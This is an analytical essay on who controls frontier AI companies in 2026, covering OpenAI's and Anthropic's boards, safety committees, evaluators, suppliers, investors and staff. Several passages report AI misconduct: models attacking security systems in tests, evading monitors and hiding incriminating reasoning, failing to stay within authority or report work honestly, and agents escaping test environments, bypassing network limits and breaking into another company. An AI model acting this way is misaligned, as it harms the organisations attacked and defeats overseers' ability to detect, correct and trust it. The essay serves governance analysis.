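Part-time directors would have found it hard to weigh the evidence on whether to release Astra, which seemed to behave better than the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but would be harder to catch if it behaved badly. In OpenAI's simulated tests, where a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task, Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra never did. But Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors.

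Six days after the release, OpenAI revised *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its main public document on the model's safety. It explained how the simulated tests related to Astra's training and added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. An expert would raise these points before approving a release, but Christiano joined the committee on the day of the revision, too late to do so before the launch.

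#### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less "lazy" than its predecessor but did not meet the company's standard for staying within its authority or for telling users what work it had done (*OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, The Business Times). It had also shown more deception in internal tests.

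OpenAI scrapped Astra 6.1 just before its developer conference. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) pointed to users who were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Managers interested only in short-term sales would probably have launched the model.

Jain's explanation suggests that managers applied their own standard and the model failed it, but the committee may still have influenced the decision. On the stronger reading of the 2025 agreements, managers needed its consent for a release, and they may have seen no point in asking with such poor test results. The summer's incidents and the political attention they had attracted also gave managers reason for caution. Jackson adds that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems, so managers could not count on the announcement to please them.

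OpenAI plans to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it works on the faults. Withholding GPT-6.1 therefore delays one version but leaves most of the underlying technology in use. If the committee had refused the release, it would soon have had to decide whether a retrained version was different enough to approve.

OpenAI had also paused training of some of its most capable models in September while it strengthened their safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had bypassed internet access restrictions on 20 September. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, but it did not publicly commit to having anyone else check that judgment.

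Jackson gives OpenAI credit for these decisions but objects that it made them alone. He argues that its rivals could take advantage of any delay, and that a company that had repeatedly failed to secure its own models should not be the only judge of whether they are safe. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies may release them. A stronger safety committee would only partly address his objection. Its members would be more independent than managers, but one company would still make the decision, which would not bind the others.

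### When AI agents acted without permission

In the incidents of summer 2026, managers temporarily lost control of their AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act on computers without step-by-step instructions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff noticed one escape from a test environment and cleaned up the affected system, but missed a second escape two days later. They shut the agents down only after the agents had broken into another AI company.

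According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and the company discovered that they were responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, five days before the two companies jointly attributed it to OpenAI's models. At Anthropic, the incidents disclosed on 30 July dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, though staff may have known about them for some of that time.

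OpenAI can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision, but that speed hardly matters when seven days pass before anyone knows there is a decision to make.

This problem differs from the one OpenAI's directors had with ChatGPT, which managers knew about and the board did not. In July 2026, even a chief executive who told the board everything could not have warned it about the attack, because nobody at the company, including the people who ran the tests, had recognised it.

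ITPro reported that OpenAI and Anthropic later admitted the incidents had gone further than they first disclosed (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). In September, Fortune (2026) reported that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, had found more websites where agents apparently built by OpenAI had acted without permission. A board that relied on management's first report in July would have underestimated the problem, even if managers had written the report in good faith.

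A committee that approves releases would not have prevented any of these incidents. Lowenstein Sandler's *For the General Counsel*, a law firm's summary of the incidents disclosed between 21 July and 4 August, notes that none arose in ordinary commercial use. They happened during cybersecurity evaluations, on models with weaker safeguards than the versions customers use. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also disclosed an incident. It sells no products and has no investors, so commercial pressure on management cannot be the whole explanation.

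The directors could have acted beforehand. In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises in which participants had to respond to a loss of control at an AI developer. The institute found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. A director who knew about those exercises could have asked how long staff would take to notice an escape, and the board could have refused to fund riskier tests until they could do so quickly enough. The board can set budgets and conditions like these in advance, but it can't vote on how to respond to an escape that nobody has noticed.

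OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all uses of Astra in which it can operate tools. The monitors alert people, who can then stop the work. This should shorten the delay considerably, but Astra evaded some monitors in tests, so monitoring will not always work. OpenAI also relied on other AI models for a significant part of the supervision of Astra's training, so a director who asks whether the training is under control is partly asking how reliable those models are.

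Directors can do more about delays in telling outsiders about incidents. Jackson writes that after OpenAI's agents accessed medical data held by the Australian government, the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks. A board could require managers to notify any affected organisation within, say, 72 hours of finding out, and check afterwards whether they had. Directors would not need technical knowledge of the model to do this.

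### Who approves the rules that models are trained on

Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution and OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, documents that describe how each company's models should behave. Whoever approves these documents has some influence over every conversation the models have, and there are far more of those than a board could supervise directly.

The Model Spec influences GPT-6 Astra's behavior indirectly, as the model's system card shows for users under 18. The Spec supplies general principles, which OpenAI's safety policies turn into stricter thresholds on subjects such as eating disorders, emotional reliance and sexual content. Engineers build these thresholds into the later stages of training and add further filters outside the model. If a board approved only the principles, employees would still decide where to set each threshold and which test results were good enough.

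A board may approve documents like OpenAI's Model Spec or leave them to managers. OpenAI's safety committee could use its approval right to claim a say over the Model Spec's safety provisions. Its say would matter more if it also approved the tests of whether models follow those provisions, because a rule that a model should stay within its authority means little until somebody decides how often the model may break it.

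The version of Claude's constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 gives the company's official decision-making processes the final say when the people and organisations Claude answers to disagree about safety. It does not expect Claude to support an employee who bypasses those processes by trying to retrain it without authorisation. Claude may decline even an official order to help with something seriously unethical, but it should not deceive or sabotage the people overseeing it.

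In principle, this makes the company's internal rules part of the model's training. A lawful board order to change Claude would count as an official decision, unlike an executive's attempt to get round that order. But Claude has no reliable way to tell the two apart, because it can't observe the board's decisions directly and a forged resolution might look the same to it as a real one.

In a dispute like OpenAI's in November 2023, Anthropic's board and staff might back different chief executives, and both sides could claim to represent the company's official processes. The engineers who controlled Claude's training and instructions would probably decide which claim had any effect. Claude's constitution might influence those engineers more than it influenced the model, because they could read it and check the board's authority for themselves.

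### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

Boards need information that managers have not selected, and outside researchers working inside AI developers might provide it. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such researchers, known as embedded evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. OpenAI's arrangement with four research organisations followed in November.

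Embedded evaluators could help directors check the evidence managers give them. An evaluator who has run the tests herself can tell a committee whether the company's summary is fair. She can also suggest questions that a director from banking or medicine might not think of, such as how closely a test resembles the model's training.

If the evaluator reports only to the managers who gave her access, the board may see her findings late or in a softened form. If managers can end her access at will, she may hesitate to criticise them. The safest arrangement would let the board's committee appoint her, receive her reports directly and approve any decision to end her access. She would also need to see models during training and testing, because that is when the summer's incidents happened.

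Evaluators will still miss things. They have to work with the company's records, and at OpenAI those records did not at first show that its agents were responsible for the attack. The Nightingale collective found its evidence on the public internet. A board would benefit from hearing from both evaluators with company access and outsiders without it, since researchers who depend on the company for access may be slower to investigate things it would prefer they didn't.

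On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would mainly risk embarrassment and the government's displeasure.

The committee adds little at the two companies discussed here, because both already had one. The auditor could be more valuable. An auditor might check whether monitoring was on during every test, whether staff investigated alarms, and whether managers reported incidents to the board on time. A competent outsider can verify these facts without predicting how a new model will behave.

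But audits normally look back over a period, and some of the incidents lasted only days. An auditor who visited in June might have found weak isolation in OpenAI's test environments, which would have been very useful, but by September the problem was already well known. Directors may also treat a clean audit of the company's procedures as evidence that its models are safe, though a model can behave unexpectedly even when the company follows every procedure.

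### What the silence about boards might mean

Boards may have been more active than the lack of recorded votes suggests. OpenAI's committee had formally requested delays twice before Kolter testified, and the public learned of this because Elon Musk had sued the company. Without the lawsuit, the table would have no entry for the committee.

Suppose that, before any search for records, there is an even chance that the committee made a formal decision on one of the two Astra models, and that such a decision would have had a 30% chance of becoming public by now. Finding no record then lowers the probability that it made one from 50% to about 41%. Someone who thought a decision would almost certainly leak would lower it much further, but the history of the two delays gives little reason to think so.

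Managers may also have anticipated the committee's wishes, in which case a change in its membership should affect what they propose. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 only 19 days after Christiano joined, which is consistent with this, but the model's test results are enough to explain the decision. A better test would compare many proposals from before and after his appointment, and only people inside the company could do this.

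The silence is just as consistent with deference, since directors who approved a confident summary in ten minutes would have left the same public record as directors who spent a week questioning the engineers. 凤凰网 reported on 10 September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and that OpenAI had not answered questions about his position. He may have been bound by confidentiality or preferred to press managers in private. Christiano, a credible witness, wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously other committee members, the board and the company's leaders took the risks, but he was describing their attitudes on his first day on the committee.

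The companies could remove much of this uncertainty without revealing trade secrets or security weaknesses. For each major model, OpenAI's committee could publish the date it considered the release, whether it consented and whether it attached conditions. Anthropic's trustees could report once a year how often they objected to a decision and how often managers changed it as a result.

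## What staff, investors and compute suppliers can withhold

Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. The companies it will pay have no seats on its board. Their influence, like that of investors and employees, comes from being able to leave or withhold something. Threatening to do so gives them much influence only if they can act in time and withstand the consequences themselves.

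### Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

Microsoft had no say in electing OpenAI's board in November 2023, but its offer of jobs to the staff helped defeat that board. OpenAI has since made it easier to separate from Microsoft. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, though OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business (Microsoft, 2025).

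The two companies amended these terms in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) says it is still OpenAI's primary cloud partner. OpenAI's products will launch first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them, but OpenAI may now serve all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, puts the share at 20%, a figure neither company has confirmed. It also reports that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had fallen to 24% by September 2026.

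Microsoft could do OpenAI great harm by refusing to run its models, but it would also harm itself. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. That was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, or from search and advertising (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). OpenAI also accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion of cloud business that Microsoft had under contract early in the year, according to Windows Central, or roughly $280 billion of future sales. At the end of September, OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for past transactions, which would be harder to collect if the refusal ruined OpenAI.

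Microsoft depends on OpenAI for technology as well as money. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming* describes a memo telling Microsoft's engineers to use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by default in one of their main coding tools, because this got more value from Microsoft's existing spending. Both companies are hedging, though. Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026) reports that Microsoft is moving to a mix of its own and other companies' models, and it owns part of Anthropic. Each year of hedging makes a break less harmful to both companies, so a threat from either becomes more credible.

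### Hosting a model and changing it

A company that hosts a model can switch it off, slow it down or refuse to sell it to certain customers. To change how the model behaves, it would need the weights in usable form, the software for further training, people who know how to use both, and permission. A host without these could still add its own filters and instructions, which would change what users see but not the model itself.

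Microsoft's rights go well beyond hosting OpenAI's models. Under the October 2025 terms, it can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and the rights it keeps cover model weights and the code for finetuning, which is further training that adjusts a finished model. On paper, Microsoft has much of what it would need to alter an OpenAI model. The April amendment keeps the licence but makes it non-exclusive, so OpenAI can offer similar rights to others. These rights don't show that Microsoft has retrained any model, and the announcements don't set out what changes it may make.

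Microsoft's licence may limit what OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can withhold. If the committee ordered the company to withdraw a model already on sale, OpenAI's staff could stop serving it within the hour, but neither announcement explains whether Microsoft would have to stop too. Blocking a model's release might not keep it from Microsoft either. The October terms gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research, including models meant only for internal use, until 2030 or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. The terms require "appropriate safety guardrails" on models developed after that point but don't define them. The committee would benefit from reading the full contract before it needs to block or withdraw a model.

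Amazon and Google rent computers to Anthropic and sell access to Claude through their own cloud services. As hosts, they could stop offering Claude to their customers, but hosting alone would not let them train it to be more or less cautious, as Anthropic's own engineers can.

### Anthropic's many suppliers

Anthropic has spread its orders widely. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, a Bloomberg report on the October prospectus, gives these amounts:

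| Supplier | Commitment | Other relationships with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Investor |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Rival developer |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion through 2033 | Investor, reseller, rival developer |
| Amazon | $110 billion through 2036 | Investor, reseller, rival developer |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Investor, reseller, rival developer |
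| Google and others, for more of Google's chips | An estimated $125–150 billion, for delivery from 2028 to 2031 | As above |

Broadcom, the largest single entry, accounts for about 18% of the $895.4 billion total, so Anthropic would still have most of its capacity if any one supplier withdrew. OpenAI was in a much weaker position when nearly all of its computing came from Microsoft. But Anthropic's suppliers are less independent of one another than they appear in the table. Broadcom helps Google make its chips, so the Broadcom leases and both Google entries, which together come to more than $400 billion, probably depend on the same technology. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most advanced chips, whoever designs them, and has at times been unable to meet Anthropic's demand. Anthropic also warns that moving its work between providers would be "costly, time-consuming"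 and might make its computing less efficient.

How quickly a supplier can leave depends on its contract. In June, Your AI Reference (2026), citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for a data centre in Memphis, and that either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice. That might be enough time to finish a training run or move it elsewhere, but hardly enough to build a replacement data centre. SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year by ending the deal, but it might accept that if it wanted the chips for its own models, which compete with Claude.

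A supplier can also apply pressure without cancelling a contract. It might deliver new chips to its own researchers first, or give its own model a better place in its online store. Worse placement would hurt Anthropic, because sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) quotes the company's warning that its reliance on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute". Outsiders would struggle to distinguish such favouritism from an ordinary shortage, and Anthropic's directors might too.

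#### Bills that continue during a pause

The contracts also put pressure on the board even when every supplier delivers as agreed. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum sums whether or not it uses the capacity, so a pause in training saves very little money. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic's costs are largely fixed while most of its revenue varies with use, so slow growth could leave it short of cash and even in default on its financing agreements.

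A single delayed release would pose little financial danger to Anthropic. The company has to pay $69.8 billion of its commitments within twelve months, and it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. If the board held back a model that would have earned $2 billion a month, a three-month delay would cost $6 billion in revenue, less than 5% of that reserve. Managers would be wrong to tell directors that the company could not survive such a delay.

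A policy of frequent delays would be hard to sustain. Anthropic's total commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, so it can meet them only by growing very fast. Directors who approved these contracts accepted a plan that leaves less room for caution in 2029 than in 2026. A board concerned with safety should probably review a ten-year computing contract as closely as a model release, even though such contracts are not normally classed as safety decisions.

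### Why the largest partners have no votes

After the listing, Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, valued the two holdings at more than $300 billion. Both holdings are entirely in non-voting Class N shares. Amazon holds 33.9% of that class, which implies that Class N makes up about 43% of Anthropic's shares.

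Both sides have reasons to prefer non-voting shares. Anthropic would not want companies that sell competing models to vote on its directors. Regulators have already examined Amazon's and Google's ties to Anthropic, and a large voting stake in a competitor would invite closer attention. American rules that require companies to report large share purchases in advance generally apply only to voting shares. The partners also give up little by forgoing votes, since the founders' 50.1% would outvote them anyway and the shares gain votes when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon would own 23.8% of Anthropic if it converted all its notes (loans exchangeable for shares), but a cap on its ownership prevented this. Amazon chose not to waive the cap, which suggests that it wanted the profits more than the appearance of control.

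A shareholder with no vote can still have influence if it also supplies chips and brings in customers. But a large stake makes a supplier's threats less credible. Each $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of Amazon's stake by about $1.9 billion. If Amazon cut off Anthropic's computing and the price fell by a fifth from the $83 at which Anthropic sold its shares, Amazon's stake would lose more than $31 billion in value, and Amazon would also lose cloud revenue. SpaceXAI appears to have no such stake to protect, so it is the more dangerous supplier for the same amount of computing.

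It is harder to predict what Amazon and Google would want in a dispute over releasing a model. They would gain from an early release as shareholders in Anthropic and resellers of its models, but they might gain from a delay because they also compete with it. Their advice to Anthropic's board would therefore deserve some suspicion, whether they favored release or delay.

### Investors' conditions and the share price

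Investors can withhold further money, and some set conditions in advance. Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and promised $20 billion more if the company meets performance targets. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and committed up to $15 billion more, also with conditions. If a target depends on revenue, a board that delays a model might cost the company part of this money.

Investors' funding conditions have more often concerned a company's structure than its models. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank reserved the right to invest much less in OpenAI if the company failed to restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI did restructure, though the attorneys general had a large part in deciding how. SoftBank's condition gave managers and directors a deadline and a reason to compromise, but it didn't require OpenAI to train or release a particular model.

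Investors in private companies also negotiate vetoes, typically over a sale of the company or new shares that rank ahead of theirs. At Anthropic, Yasmin Razavi's seat gave the preferred shareholders a say on the board before the listing, but their main power was that they could refuse to invest more. The company lost more than $8 billion on its operations in 2025 and would soon need more money from them.

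Anthropic now needs its investors much less. Mowshowitz estimates that it had spent very little of the $141 billion it raised before the listing. The listing brought in another $81.3 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a private sale to partners including Nvidia, Broadcom and TSMC. If Google withheld its last $20 billion, Anthropic could probably raise the money elsewhere. Investors as a group lost their board seat and much of their bargaining power within a few weeks.

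In return, investors got a share price, which lets thousands of them react to a decision on the day the company announces it. But they cannot remove the founders, and selling shares to one another takes no money out of Anthropic's accounts. Owners of more than 0.5% have agreed to keep most or all of their shares for up to a year. Investors also cannot easily claim that they were misled, because the prospectus, according to NDTV Profit, warned that the company's public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

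A falling share price affects the company mainly through its staff. An engineer who is due $1 million in shares over the next few years would lose $250,000 if the price fell by a quarter. Anthropic could make up the difference with more shares, at other shareholders' expense, or risk losing her to a rival. Managers who expect this may prefer a release that pleases the market, and can act on that preference long before a proposal reaches the board. This affects release timing and which products the company builds. Investors who sell because of a delay are not asking for a model that deceives its users, and they would also sell if a careless release led to another break-in.

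### What employees can do

Employees directly influence a model's behaviour because they choose the training data, write the tests and set the thresholds. They can also refuse to work on the model. A single engineer can do this immediately, but the refusal usually achieves little because a manager can give the task to someone else.

The OpenAI employees who signed the 2023 letter had a leader they wanted to follow and a promise of jobs at Microsoft. Employees who want a model delayed rarely have either. Rival developers might hire them all, but would have them work on equally powerful models. Their threat to quit is therefore weakest for slowing down the whole industry, which is where safety directors would most like their help.

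In July 2026 staff wrote another open letter. *Pacing the Frontier* was about the speed of AI development, whereas the 2023 letter was about who should run one company. In September Dario Amodei published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. The similar titles suggest that he had taken up at least part of the staff's case, though by then the summer's incidents had given him reasons of his own. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would take the essay's other steps only if the whole industry did. If the letter affected Anthropic's own conduct, it changed only who may inspect the models. The company remained free to train them as fast as before.

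Resigning is a more expensive way to object. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so he gave up shares he would have received by staying. This makes his warning more believable, since he had a financial reason to keep quiet. His resignation did not stop a training run, and Anthropic lost an employee who might have argued against the next one.

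#### Shares that employees can sell

Anthropic's listing makes it financially easier for employees to leave. Staff at a private company often have to wait for management to arrange a sale before they can sell their shares, as OpenAI's employees were waiting in November 2023. Anthropic's non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, and most holders will be free to sell the rest within 180 days. An employee with $5 million in vested shares could therefore raise $500,000 at once, and would soon be able to leave without needing the company to arrange a sale of the rest.

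This should make principled resignations easier for people who joined early. New recruits still lose a lot by leaving, because most of their shares have not vested. Everyone who keeps their shares also has a reason to dislike delays. If withholding a model cut the share price by 20%, the employee who had sold a tenth of her $5 million would lose $900,000 on the rest. She might support the delay anyway, but a board should not assume that staff who care about safety will ignore money when they judge it.

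### If AI does the research

Staff have leverage because the company cannot make progress without them. If AI models did most of the research, a mass resignation would slow the company less, and managers would have less reason to agree to staff demands.

Anthropic's figures show how quickly this could happen. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. But Anthropic produced the figure itself, using its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised the tasks that Claude led. Claude's share of the value may also be smaller than its share of the work if people keep the hardest problems for themselves. And Anthropic published the figure shortly before selling shares on a plan that, in Mowshowitz's reading, depends on AI developing better AI. The rise is steep enough that it probably reflects a real change,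 but 26% is a poor measure of how many employees the company could do without.

How much research would continue after researchers left depends mostly on how much AI-led work the remaining staff could supervise. The table gives the share that would continue if nine in ten researchers left, first if each person who stayed could supervise only as much AI-led work as before, and then if those who stayed could supervise all of it.

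| Research led by AI | Continues if supervision cannot stretch | Continues if the remaining staff can supervise everything |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 26% | 10% | 33% |
| 80% | 10% | 82% |

At 26%, a walkout would still stop at least two-thirds of the research, so staff could not have lost most of their leverage by August 2026. At 80%, the result depends almost entirely on how many AI agents one person can oversee. The incidents of July 2026, when OpenAI took a week to discover what its agents had done, suggest that nobody could yet safely oversee large numbers of them, though a company in a crisis might try. The company would also keep earning money from its existing models while it recruited, if enough engineers stayed to run them.

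Much of the leverage that staff lost would go to whoever controlled the AI agents, usually the chief executive and a few senior engineers. They decide what the agents work on and who may use them, which is an example of what Rajan and Zingales describe as power that comes from access. Compute suppliers would also gain leverage, because research that people once did partly at a whiteboard would need chips at every step, and a supplier could interrupt it by withholding them.

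Automation might also help a board. If OpenAI's directors had been able to keep research going with a tenth of the staff in 2023, they might have withstood the employees' threat to quit. But they would have needed engineers who obeyed them to hold the passwords. If the chief executive's allies had held the passwords, automation would have helped him instead, since he could have ignored both the directors and any employees who sided with them.

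The opposite view is that the people who remain will each matter more. If twenty researchers supervise work that once took a thousand, losing any five removes a quarter of the supervision. Five people can also agree on a demand without collecting hundreds of signatures. The remaining researchers would understand the models better than anyone else, and a rival would pay a great deal to hire them.

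A small group of hard-to-replace staff would probably have leverage for a while, but it would be easier to manage than a large workforce. A chief executive could choose its members for their loyalty or pay them to stay. Paying twenty people $50 million each per year would cost $1 billion, about 1.4% of what Anthropic must pay on its commitments in the next twelve months. The group would keep its leverage only while replacing its members took months, and would lose most of it if AI agents recorded how everything worked and could train a newcomer in a week.

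Much of what any board hears about a lapse begins with an employee who noticed it, as it did at OpenAI in 2023. If a lab had twenty researchers instead of a thousand, far fewer people could notice a lapse, and anyone who reported one anonymously would soon be identified. The board would therefore lose some of this information even if those twenty were both powerful and cautious.
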